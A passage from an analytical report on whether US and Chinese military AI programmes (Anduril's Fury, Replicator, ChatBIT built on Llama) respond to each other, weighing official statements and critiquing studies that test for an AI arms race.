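Chinese state television's *China showcases unmanned aerial combat weapons* (CGTN, 2025) lists "unmanned wing planes" among the aircraft in the parade. Three unnamed American officials told The New York Times that the parade convinced the Pentagon its combat drone programme lagged behind China's. The Times reports that officials then pushed companies to do more. One defence official said that Anduril's start, three months ahead of schedule, was part of an effort to close the gap.

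The drone and the factory were both planned long before the parade. In 2023, Anduril bought the company that had developed the Fury, according to the Congressional Research Service. When the U.S. Air Force chose Anduril to build test aircraft in April 2024, it already planned to decide on production in fiscal 2026. *Anduril selects Columbus, Ohio to house Arsenal-1 ‘hyperscale’ factory* (Rosenberg) reports that Anduril spent a year looking for a factory site. Anduril (2025) announced its choice on 16 January 2025, nearly eight months before the parade.

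Anduril was already speeding up the factory before the parade, which makes the parade a less likely explanation for its speed. In March 2026 Keith Flynn, the company's head of production, said that it had first planned to open the site in early 2027 and then moved the opening to mid-2026, about six months or more earlier (Cushman, *Anduril's Arsenal-1 facility aims to provide flexible capacity for defence production*). Flynn did not say when the plan changed, but the factory's first announcement already gave July 2026 as the target, so the change came before the parade (Ohio Governor's Office, *Ohio Partners with Anduril to “Rebuild the Arsenal”*). When the factory was announced, Anduril's strategy chief said that customers needed the weapons soon and that taking over an existing building would save time (Breaking Defense, *Anduril picks Columbus for new ‘Arsenal’ factory*, 2025).

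The start of production then moved again, from July to March 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) reports that Anduril announced the start on 23 March. In January 2026 the company had said that it expected to begin by the second quarter, according to Chomsky's *Anduril advances Arsenal-1 project in Ohio*. It must therefore have brought the date forward between January 2025 and January 2026. The parade falls within that year, so it could be the cause, but no public record shows which came first. Anduril had hired its first 25 Ohio workers in July 2025, but it would probably have needed them by then even for a July 2026 start.

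American officials may also have known about the Chinese drones before the parade. *China's New Drone Wingmen Look Set For Military Parade Unveiling* (Trevithick, 2025), published on 21 July, described satellite images that showed the drones, or mock-ups of them, during parade preparations. Anduril could therefore have been reacting to the drones even if it brought the start forward in August.

People at Anduril give different accounts. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, spoke of "a lot of this pressure from the department" in Axios' *Anduril's Ohio weapons plant goes live "in a matter of weeks"* (2026), but he was discussing the government's complaints about arms production in general. Luckey also said that the company had to build before it had orders because a war over Taiwan might start before the weapons were ready. That is a reaction to a possible Chinese invasion rather than to Chinese drones.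 John Malone, who runs Fury production, said in July that his team's timelines had never changed and that he had felt no pressure to hurry, according to Axios' *Anduril takes its first Ohio victory lap* (2026).

Malone may have been talking only about the assembly line, or the executives above him may have felt pressure that never reached him. He may also have understood the July target differently. Defense News (2026) reports that the first Ohio-built aircraft left the line on 27 July, so the factory was on time if the target was to finish a drone in July. But the governor's office had written of products "manufactured beginning in July 2026", which more naturally means that work would start then. Both sides also have a stake in their accounts, since officials want to seem quick to answer China and a manager would rather not seem to have rushed.

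Some evidence suggests that the Air Force hurried General Atomics too, as it probably would have if the parade had alarmed it. On 17 June 2026 it gave both companies production contracts, four months ahead of schedule, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. But the colonel in charge said the early award showed that both designs were mature. The war with Iran may have added urgency by then, but it began in late February, too late to explain the new start date that Anduril had given in January.

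The early start and the Chinese display are both documented, but the claim that one led to the other comes from a single unnamed official. If the official is right, the reaction brought the start forward by 100 days. At the factory's initial goal of 50 aircraft a year, that is about 14 drones, and fewer in practice because the first one took four months to build.

### Replicator and China's numbers

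According to Breaking Defense, Hicks, who launched Replicator, said on 28 August 2023 that it was a response to China's biggest military advantage, "which is mass. More ships. More missiles. More people". The Pentagon planned to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. *Move Fast and Scale*, a history of the initiative that Hicks later wrote with her former speechwriter, Sherman, describes its main motive as the need to deter aggression as the PLA rapidly modernized.

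This is much better evidence than a remark by an anonymous official, because Hicks knew why she had acted and the later account is detailed. It is not neutral, since Hicks and Sherman were defending their own work and China was the justification Congress was most likely to accept. Even so, they had little reason to invent a concern the Pentagon had been expressing for years.

Replicator was a response to the size of China's forces rather than to their AI. Chinese commercial technology also helped shape the programme, though. Hicks and Sherman complain that the Chinese company DJI had taken over most of the market for small drones and many of their parts, so the American military had to work around a Chinese supply chain.

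China's numbers are less useful for explaining why Replicator began in August 2023. The PLA had been modernizing for twenty years, as Hicks noted in the same speech, according to VOA. Hicks and Sherman do not mention any particular Chinese move that summer. Most of the dates in their account are domestic:

- In 2021 Hicks ordered a study of why new technology so often failed to reach the troops.
- In April 2022 she met companies in California and realized that she was no longer hearing new complaints, only old ones that nobody had fixed.
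- In April 2023 the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, the Defense Innovation Unit, got a new director who reported straight to the defence secretary.
- Later that year, officials were preparing a five-year budget plan that Hicks saw as the administration's last major chance to put money into autonomy. Congress would want to see progress first.

Replicator seems to have been designed to counter China, but to have started when it did because of the American political calendar. We can only infer how much smaller or later the programme would have been if the PLA had grown more slowly. Hicks and Sherman think that the Pentagon usually buys quickly only in wartime, and describe how Robert Gates, an earlier defence secretary, had to force drones on a reluctant Air Force during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Without a war or a rival like China, similar resistance might have stopped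 Replicator.

### The war in Ukraine as a common shock

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed both countries towards drones. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Hicks said in December 2024 that the war had accelerated the use of cheap autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon had embraced this trend through Replicator. When the heads of two Pentagon drone programmes appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in March 2026, its chairman opened by saying that the war had "forever changed the character of modern warfare".

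The evidence on China is weaker. Aita argues that the PLA has built several lessons of the war in Ukraine into its plans for intelligentized warfare, including coordinated drone swarms, jamming and long-range precision strikes. The PLA's request for rapid translation of Ukrainian documents suggests that it was studying the war closely. But Aita is a Japanese researcher interpreting Chinese plans from outside, and neither piece of evidence links a particular Chinese drone to the war.

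Other countries responded as well, as we would expect if the cause were a common shock. In February 2026 Germany, France, Italy, Britain and Poland agreed to develop a joint air defence system against drones. Kempkey and colleagues think that wars of this kind are likely to speed up military AI competition by showing what works in battle.

The dates limit how much the war in Ukraine can explain. The Valkyrie, the FH-97 and Project Maven all came before the invasion. The US Air Force announced its wingman programme at about the time of the invasion, too soon to have designed it around lessons from the fighting. The Ukrainians also had most success with racing drones and other improvised weapons, whereas an American wingman is a jet that may cost up to about $30 million. The war explains the cheap drones in Replicator and later American programmes much better.

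The war and the rivalry with China can also both motivate the same programme. In January 2025 Jake Sullivan, the White House national security adviser, pointed to Iranian-designed Shahed drones and Houthi missiles as proof that simple weapons could have a large effect, according to Breaking Defense. He wanted the United States to build more such weapons alongside its expensive ones. Recent wars may have given Washington the idea of buying cheap drones in bulk, and the size of China's forces may have given it a reason to do so. One way to separate the two motives is to look at where the drones go. In late 2025 the US military sent a squadron of cheap attack drones to the Middle East, so at least some of the demand did not come from the rivalry with China.

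### Meta's Llama model

Over four days in November 2024, the US and China each seemed to adopt the same American AI model because the other had. On 1 November, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) described how researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science had turned Llama, Meta's downloadable AI model, into a military assistant called ChatBIT. Reuters also reported on the research. On 4 November, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, although Llama's licence prohibited military use.

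Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT in March 2024, about thirteen months after Meta introduced the first Llama and nearly eight months before it made the exception for American defence, so they cannot have been reacting to the exception. They wanted a tool to analyse public information and answer military questions, and they tested it against another small model based on Llama. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose radar-jamming settings in simulated air combat, and raised their system's score by about 25% to 31%. Cheung concludes that such work is improving China's defence capabilities, but published experiments don't show that any PLA unit used the results.

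The dates are only weak evidence that Meta was reacting to the reports. Meta's announcement named more than a dozen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, and some were already building on Llama. Oracle, for example, was using it to help aircraft technicians search maintenance records. Meta could hardly have arranged all this in the three days between the reports and its announcement. It did know about the Reuters story before it appeared, because it gave Reuters a comment, but that probably gave it only days or weeks of extra time.

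The reports could have affected when Meta made the announcement or how the company presented it. Llama had just turned up in Chinese military research, so it was useful for Meta to announce that the model was helping American forces. But Meta also wanted government business, and on 24 October the White House had told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. If emails showed that Meta had set the announcement for early November before Reuters first contacted it, that would rule out the reports as the reason for the timing. If they showed that Meta had planned a later date and then brought it forward, the reports would be a likely cause.

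## What can official statements show?

Officials sometimes cite the rival country as their reason for a programme, as Hicks did for Replicator. How strong this evidence is depends on who made the statement, who the audience was and what the speaker wanted from that audience.

### Who is speaking

Officials who helped to decide on a programme, such as Xi, Hegseth and the heads of the Pentagon's technology offices, know at least part of the reason for it. A spokesperson presents the government's position, usually in answer to reporters, and may know nothing about how the PLA chose its software. Commentators close to a government may be well informed, but they cannot commit it to anything.

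News reports can blur the difference between a government's statements and an individual's. In September 2026 Victor Gao, vice-president of a think tank called the Centre for China and Globalisation, told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and suggested that China's control of rare earths could limit American military AI. *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article on the speech, attributes the warning in its headline to China rather than to Gao.

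Foreign ministry spokespeople were more conciliatory that month. On 9 September Mao Ning said that the two countries "should strengthen cooperation" on AI, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026). Later in the month, after a state visit, reporters asked why Washington's account of the talks used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A spokesperson replied that China respected the choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Gao is not an official, so the contrast between his threats and these courteous statements does not show that Beijing's position softened over those three weeks.

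### Chinese statements about American military AI

The Chinese defence ministry's clearest statement came on 11 March 2026. A reporter asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI heavily in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could make the disaster in the film *The Terminator* come true. He also opposed using a lead in AI to "pursue absolute military dominance". The answer shows that the ministry was following American military AI, but Jiang did not say China would build anything because of it.

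China's Ministry of National Defense released the answer, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, in Chinese and English. In the English version, the ministry says China believes that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese version has only the more general principle that people should remain in charge of military AI. Xinhua's English report, carried by China Daily (2026), put the extra clause in its first sentence. The ministry says in its English transcripts, such as *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense* (2025), that the Chinese text prevails. A researcher who read only English would therefore record a commitment that is missing from the authoritative Chinese text.

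Officials from both countries, or people close to them, sometimes say directly what prompted a programme. In early March 2026 a Chinese television reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, about American plans to use AI to search China's power grids for weaknesses. The reporter quoted an unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's views, who had called the plans "a response to what's coming out of China". Mao rejected this, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). She said that the United States had attacked Chinese infrastructure "even before the development of AI", in effect claiming that it would do so whatever China did. She also promised to protect China's networks with "all measures necessary", but named no programme.

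Other Chinese officials have given reasons that do not involve the United States. In June 2026 Shen Jian, the disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting that military AI was an "irreversible trend", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). This is the technological explanation, but it also lets a diplomat avoid discussing China's own choices. In July Xi criticized American limits on sharing technology, but his offers were civilian, including a weather-warning tool for 30 countries and 5,000 training places, as reported in PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*.

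Chinese officials have good reasons not to admit that China is reacting to the United States. Mao attributes China's progress in AI to self-reliance, and admitting that the PLA was responding to the Pentagon would also support American warnings about China. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that China is not reacting.

### American statements about China

American officials have the opposite incentive when they ask Congress for money. Yet some of the most important American documents hardly mention China. In a January 2026 strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), Hegseth ordered the services to adopt AI and called the change a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America. He referred to adversaries and to an "AI arms race", but never named China. One of his most specific orders was to install the latest models within 30 days of their public release,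 which means the pace of these updates will depend on American companies rather than the PLA.

In a speech on the strategy, Hegseth put it differently, saying that America had been running "a peacetime science fair while our adversaries are running a wartime arms race", according to Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead*. The memo is probably a better guide to his reasons than the speech, because its readers had to carry it out. But it has a classified annex, which may discuss China.

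The Pentagon's chief AI officer came closer to claiming a reaction. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) gave a House subcommittee six lessons behind the strategy. Five were about using commercial technology, building on the strengths of American forces, buying faster, organizing data and making cheap drones as Ukraine does. In the sixth, about adversaries, Stanley said that the Chinese state had invested $150–300 billion in energy and computing for AI in recent decades, and that Iran had attacked commercial data centres in the Gulf. The Pentagon's "response" was the AI Arsenal, a network of computing centres ranging from national sites of at least 100 megawatts to portable units.

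The dates do not fit this account well. Hegseth's memo had already ordered substantial investment in computing, "from datacenters to the edge", before the war with Iran began. The Iranian attacks may explain why Stanley stressed units that are easy to move and replace, but not why the Pentagon wanted more computing power. Chinese investment spread over decades does not explain why the decision came in 2026. Stanley also compared the Chinese figure with tens of billions of dollars of federal investment, leaving out American companies, which he said spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

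Five days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, testified to a Senate subcommittee. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), shows how a question can lead an official to talk about China. Michael's opening remarks mentioned adversaries but not China. Then Senator Elissa Slotkin asked why America had to win "the classified AI race against China". Michael answered that Chinese developers were copying American models cheaply and removing their safeguards, and that the Communist Party could direct companies to build whatever it wanted. These are reasons to protect American models and work more closely with the companies that make them. They do not explain the two large requests he described later, for the AI Arsenal and an autonomous warfare group, which he said were for fighting "the next war".

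### Who gains from talk of a race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing such a race back to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. The table gives some of the article's examples. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most mental tasks as well as people can.

| Year | Speaker | What they said about China | What they wanted |
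|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | It had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars from the government |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Its companies would pull ahead if America restricted innovation | Fewer limits on uses such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | Its plans and progress should concern all Americans | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI |
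| 2024 | Opponents of a California bill | It would take the lead in AI | No compulsory safety tests |
| 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a defence contractor | Its AI was surging | A five-point plan to win the "AI war" |

An intelligence official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Politicians use the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican saying "we are in an arms race with China", and argues that such talk has weakened US regulation.

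People also cite the race to argue for opposite policies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. If people can cite the race in support of either policy, a speaker's mention of it is weak evidence of what China has done.

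A self-interested claim can still be true, and it can cause a reaction even if it is false. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI. If the Pentagon raised its budget because of his testimony, it was reacting to his description of China.

### Turning statements into data

Reporters tend to quote the most dramatic remarks, so a collection of their quotations will exaggerate how often officials talk about reacting to the other country. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a fixed set of texts before they read any. They might use every monthly press conference held by China's defence ministry over five years, and every written statement by Pentagon technology officials to the armed services committees.

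*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) gives an example of such rules in its study of 44 American and Chinese documents on AI. Government sources had to be official, national documents, except for two proposed Chinese AI laws, and the study went back to 2021 where documents were scarce. Exceptions like these are reasonable if researchers explain them, but each one also gives them a chance to pick texts that support the answer they expect.

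The next step is to write rules for classifying the statements. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares language models with people at this task, includes rules that define a category, describe what belongs in it and what does not, and warn about borderline cases. A rule for claims of reaction might be:

- **Yes:** the speaker gives the rival's military AI as a reason for a programme of their own country.
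- **No:** the speaker only mentions or criticizes the rival's AI.
- **Borderline:** the speaker blames unnamed adversaries, or the rival's other forces or commercial AI.

Under this rule, Jiang's answer counts as a no. Hegseth's memo is borderline. Stanley's statement is too, because the Chinese investment he described was not specifically military. None of the officials named above gave a clear yes.

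Two people should then classify the same statements separately. Suppose each reads 200 statements and marks 20 as claims of reaction, but only 10 of these are the same. They agree on 180 statements, or 90%, which sounds good. But two people who each marked a tenth of the statements at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

Kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

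A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.44, the two readers should discuss their disagreements, improve the rule and test it on new statements.

Counting words is quicker but riskier when the documents are in different languages. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both safety and security. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), an analysis of AI governance documents, the word most closely associated with *anquan* in the Chinese texts was "stability", while the word most closely associated with "safety" in the American texts was "robustness". A word count that treated *anquan* and "safety" as equivalent would be comparing different concerns.

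Finally, researchers need to compare statements about AI with statements on other subjects. In April 2025 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman condemned an American intelligence assessment and called the United States an empire of hacking, according to China Daily's *Beijing: Smearing China can't help US remove 'hacking empire' label* (2025). If the ministry is equally harsh about hacking, arms sales to Taiwan and AI, its harshness about AI probably reflects its general relations with the United States. A rise in criticism of American AI after the Pentagon launches an AI programme would be better evidence of a reaction if criticism on the other subjects stayed the same. Researchers should compare the share of answers on each subject that are critical, rather than the number, because reporters largely decide how often each subject comes up.

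### When words cost something

Jiang's warning cost the PLA nothing, and researchers who study signals between states give more weight to costly ones. A CSET brief on AI defines these as words or actions that the sender cannot back down from without some loss, and describes four ways to create them. A government can make a public promise that it would be embarrassing to break, or spend money in advance, for example on facilities for testing AI. It can accept a continuing expense, such as accounting for the chips in its data centres. It can also invest in something that may later make up for the initial expense, such as AI models that are easier to interpret.

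Spending is evidence that a government means to do what it says, but not that it has given its true reason. If Congress pays for the AI Arsenal, that will show that Washington wanted more computing power, but Washington would also have spent the money if the real reason was better commercial AI. The stated reason would be more convincing if spending changed as that reason became stronger or weaker, for instance if the Pentagon cut its plans after learning that Chinese investment was lower than it had thought.

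Comparing words with actions can also mislead, because a country can want limits that bind everyone and still build weapons while there are none. In September 2024 He Lei, a retired general and former deputy head of the Academy of Military Science, called for UN limits on AI in war. Researchers at the same academy had already built ChatBIT from Meta's Llama. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* treats this as proof that Beijing is not interested in reducing the risks, which is too strong a conclusion.

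Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Michael told the senators that, in the latest evaluation by a government standards agency, America's lead over China had grown by a few months. An official asking for money would gain more from reporting a shrinking lead. But he partly credited efforts to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, so he was also praising the administration's work. The Chinese experts in Bresnick's study who said that China was behind may have been hoping for funding. If a PLA buyer admitted to changing an order because of an American AI programme, that would be much stronger evidence, since it would contradict Beijing's emphasis on self-reliance.

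### How threat assessments can cause a reaction

Officials mostly learn about a rival's programmes from assessments rather than first hand, and the people who write these assessments often recommend a response. For example, Probasco and colleagues concluded in a CSET report that the PLA's small, fast purchases "should further motivate U.S. leaders to support defense acquisition reform", meaning faster and simpler military buying. If the Pentagon took this advice, it would be changing how it buys weapons in response to Chinese tenders, even if the Chinese suppliers never delivered anything.

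The word "further" matters because reform had already begun. Congress had granted new buying powers in the fiscal 2026 defence law, passed in December 2025, before the report came out. The report could therefore have added to the pressure for reform but not started it. Probasco and colleagues also recommended talks with China on the responsible use of AI in military decisions, so an assessment can encourage restraint as well as competition.

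Washington could also react to a Chinese programme that does not exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Altman had said in 2017 that China had such a programme, but Transformer reports that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI.

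Assessments can prompt reactions in Beijing too. In March 2026 Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned that the US push to put AI into its forces could stimulate a global arms race, according to the Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. A PLA planner who read this warning might still treat it as a reason to buy more AI.

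American hearings sometimes show that policymakers have received an assessment of China's progress. Senator Slotkin said she had attended a classified briefing on the AI race and understood China to be 6 to 12 months behind. To show that such a briefing changed a decision, a researcher would compare what a senator supported before and after it.

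## What have studies of a US–China AI arms race concluded?

Most scholars who have asked whether the United States and China are in an AI arms race have said no. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, found too little military spending on AI to justify the term. Shkurti Özdemir preferred "arms competition". Karaca (2026), in a Turkish master's thesis titled *The Military AI Competition Between the United States and China*, also concluded that it is not a race. Kot (2025), however, defended the term "arms race" as a metaphor in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*.

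| Study | What an arms race requires | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre | Abnormally fast growth in two rivals' military spending, caused by the rivalry | An estimate of American military AI spending in 2020 | No arms race, but a security competition |
| Shkurti Özdemir | A rivalry so intense that war is a serious possibility | Strategies, official documents and data on AI development | An arms competition, driven mainly by technology |
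| Karaca | Four conditions, including a sudden and continuous rise in both countries' military spending | Military spending data, for that condition | No arms race |
| Kot | Narrowly, a competitive build-up of forces; broadly, states competing because they fear falling behind | The history of American export controls on China | Little sign of a race in the narrow sense, but one in the broad sense |

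All three negative verdicts could be right even if one country is reacting to the other, because a reaction need not meet any of these definitions of an arms race. Suppose the Pentagon buys a $200 million system to defeat a Chinese drone swarm, and would not have bought it otherwise. The purchase is a reaction, but it is too small to affect total spending noticeably, China may not respond to it, and it doesn't make war likely.

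The studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kot accepts that neither country is spending abnormal amounts on AI weapons, and Scharre accepts that countries may be racing to adopt AI across their economies.

### Wallace's spending test

Scharre took his definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, who described an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more nations. The growth must come from military competition rather than domestic forces. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and each country's foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on those of its rivals. Wallace put ordinary growth in military spending at 4–5% a year after inflation, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 20–25%.

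Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met two of the conditions for an arms race, comparable capabilities and linked policies, but that military AI did not meet the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government had found $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the Pentagon's budget for fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the total. Private companies were spending much more on AI, but mostly not on weapons.

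This argument is flawed because 0.7% is AI's share of the budget, whereas Wallace's threshold is for the budget's growth rate. With such a small share, even a huge increase in AI spending would add little to the total. Suppose a country spends $700 billion on its military, including $5 billion on AI, and doubles its AI spending three years in a row while other spending stays the same. AI spending reaches $40 billion, but the total grows by only 0.7%, 1.4% and 2.8% in those years. Even with ordinary growth of 4–5% added, the budget would grow by less than 10% a year.

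Applying the threshold to AI spending alone has the opposite problem, because spending on almost any new technology grows quickly from a small base. The Pentagon's $58.5 billion AI request for fiscal 2027 is nearly twelve times the 2020 estimate, equivalent to growth of about 42% a year. Without the data centres, the request is two and a half times the estimate, or about 14% a year before inflation. These rates are rough because the request and the estimate count different things. The Pentagon's spending on AI for medical records might pass the same test, but that would not make it an arms race.

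Wallace's definition also requires the growth to be simultaneous, and there is no reliable series for Chinese military AI spending. The 2027 request weakens Scharre's argument that the sums are small, but it therefore does not show that there is a race. Scharre gave much the same verdict in October 2025, six months before the request came out, when he told Rodriguez that the two countries were in an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever organization learns to use AI well.

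### Total military spending as a measure

Karaca sets four conditions for an arms race between two states. They must disagree about the balance of power, have a "functional military relationship", have access to new technology that can produce new weapons, and both increase military spending suddenly and continuously. Karaca finds that the US–China AI rivalry met the first three conditions but not the fourth.

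This last condition is hard to satisfy because it excludes steady increases, single jumps and increases on only one side. The two countries were far from meeting it between 2008 and 2022, when, according to figures that Shkurti Özdemir cites, China's defence spending rose by 110% and America's fell by 14%. Chinese spending grew by an average of about 5.4% a year, only slightly above what Wallace considered ordinary, while American spending shrank by about 1% a year. The American decline doesn't mean that Washington was ignoring China, because it withdrew most of its forces from Iraq and Afghanistan over the same period.

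The fiscal 2027 request, published two months after Karaca's thesis, could have changed the American side of this comparison. If Congress had approved all of it, including the extra $350 billion, total spending would have risen by well over 10%. But a one-year jump is not a continuous rise, and more than two-thirds of the extra money was for things other than AI data centres and drones. A researcher who relied on total spending might have concluded that there was an AI arms race mainly because of other purchases.

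Total spending suits Wallace's question of whether arms races lead to war, since two countries that strain their budgets to out-arm each other may well be closer to fighting. Even for that purpose, Scharre notes that some scholars use different thresholds and others have no clear number. Under Wallace's figures, military spending growth of 7% a year falls between normal growth and an arms race.

Total spending is a poor measure of whether one country's military AI affects the other's, because an armed force can respond to a rival without a bigger total budget. It can move money from other weapons, use software that companies developed at their own expense, or let its existing weapons act with less human supervision.

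Spending data also cannot show whether military AI meets the part of Wallace's definition that concerns cause. Scharre found that military AI did not meet the spending part, so he did not need to ask whether rivalry or domestic forces drove the spending. We therefore cannot use his conclusion to judge whether particular American or Chinese programmes were reactions to each other.

### Reactions that need little money

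Scharre expects countries to react to each other, but he thinks the rivalry is better described as a security dilemma than as an arms race. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States would do if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than humans could, even if the decisions were worse. If each side automated more to keep up, both could lose control over how a war escalates.

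Scharre compares this to the evolutionary arms race between predators and prey. Such a race would involve faster decisions rather than bigger budgets, so Wallace's test would miss it. But Work's question was hypothetical. Scharre's example of an actual reaction is from the First World War, when Germany's interest in chemical weapons came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. He does not identify an American or Chinese decision to automate something because the other side had done so.

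Competition could also lead armed forces to test their AI less thoroughly. Scharre illustrates the danger with the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. This pressure came from a budget rather than a rival, so anyone who finds a Chinese or American AI programme skipping tests would need to rule out a similar deadline before blaming the rivalry.

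AI may make overreaction more likely because outsiders find it hard to measure. Scharre told Rodriguez that a country can count its rival's aircraft but can't easily tell whose software for controlling a drone swarm is better. Shkurti Özdemir argues that this uncertainty leads each state to assume the worst.

### Technology as the main cause

Shkurti Özdemir examined causes more directly than the spending studies did. She compared the two countries' data, computing power, skilled workers, research, patents and investment, and applied Barry Buzan's three models. Under the action-reaction model, she considered each side's motives, the size and timing of its moves, and how aware it was of reacting to the other. She concluded that outside threats and domestic pressures both mattered, but that the need to keep up with technology mattered most.

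Awareness is the easiest of these to document. Shkurti Özdemir writes that each country's AI security strategy directly targets the other's progress. But a country can watch a rival without reacting to it, and her method was not designed to estimate what either country would have done otherwise. According to a review in Insight Turkey, a journal she helps to edit, she looks for "systemic-level patterns rather than single-event causality" in her book.

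The framework also makes technology likely to rank as the most important cause, because Buzan treats it as the setting for the other two and every military AI programme depends on AI technology. Technology is therefore necessary, but it doesn't follow that rivalry had less effect on when the programmes began or how large they became.

Comparing the United States and China with countries that have similar technology but no comparable rival might not show whether the two are reacting to each other. Chatham House (2026) reports that more countries are trying to develop their own AI, which we would expect if technology were the driver. But it attributes the trend partly to geopolitical tension and worries about depending on foreign technology, so some of these countries may also be reacting to the United States or China.

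Shkurti Özdemir prefers "competition" to "race" mostly because she thinks neither country is willing to start a direct war with the other, at least in the short term. If a crisis over Taiwan made war likely next year, the same AI programmes might count as part of an arms race, even though their origins hadn't changed. She doesn't use the terms consistently. Her introduction refers to "the kind of arms race exemplified by the current competition" between the two countries.

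Other researchers have also looked for a term between the two. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, wrote that the contest was clearly a competition but not a classic arms race. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, prefer "geopolitical innovation race". Their article draws on a peer-reviewed study in *Geopolitics*. According to a summary by their research group, PEASEC, the study found that security and economic aims were mixed with a desire for status. That desire doesn't fit neatly into Buzan's models, because a government that wants to lead in AI for prestige may respond to a rival's success even if it sees no threat in it.

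A military AI programme can also result from both domestic causes and reaction to a rival. *Algorithmic Bipolarity* (Şahin, 2026) studies the rivalry using neoclassical realism, a theory in which pressure from abroad affects policy through a country's leaders and institutions. On this view, China could start a programme because of an American one, while the PLA's bureaucracy determines its size and design.

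### The case for action and reaction

Writers who see the two programmes as reactions to each other usually point to fear as the cause. Cai and colleagues argue that military AI has led both countries to develop intelligent weapons much faster. In its policy, the US names China as a strategic competitor and insists on keeping the lead in AI, while China sees American AI weapons as an attempt to contain it and upset the strategic balance. A commentary in China-US Focus adds that the two sides lack trust and good channels of communication, so each fears falling behind and invests faster. *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, a peer-reviewed forum by Eslami, Vieira and colleagues, also treats such races as real and connects them with supply chains and shifting alliances.

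If Chinese planners believe that American AI weapons are meant to contain China, they have a motive to respond. But fear is present throughout the rivalry, so it can't explain why a particular programme began when it did. The argument would be stronger if it rested on something that one country changed after the other acted.

Kempkey and colleagues suggest that smaller wars bring about such changes by showing what works in battle. They also describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as trading battlefield lessons, which could let the PLA learn from wars it isn't fighting. They admit that the two steps of their argument, that wars speed up military AI and that this makes Washington and Beijing race each other, are "not equally secure". The first could be true without the second, because the wars may only be common shocks to both countries.

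Kot offers the best-documented case of one side responding to the other, though the response is in trade policy rather than weapons. Kot argues that a state's ability to tell a rival's civilian technology from its military technology depends partly on how far the rival's companies must serve the state and how closely its civilian and military industries are connected. Kot predicted that American export controls would tighten as Chinese companies seemed more closely tied to the state and the PLA, and used process tracing to follow the controls from the Korean War to 2025.

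| Period | How Washington saw China | How separate China's civilian industry seemed | American controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | An enemy | Not separate | Near-total embargo |
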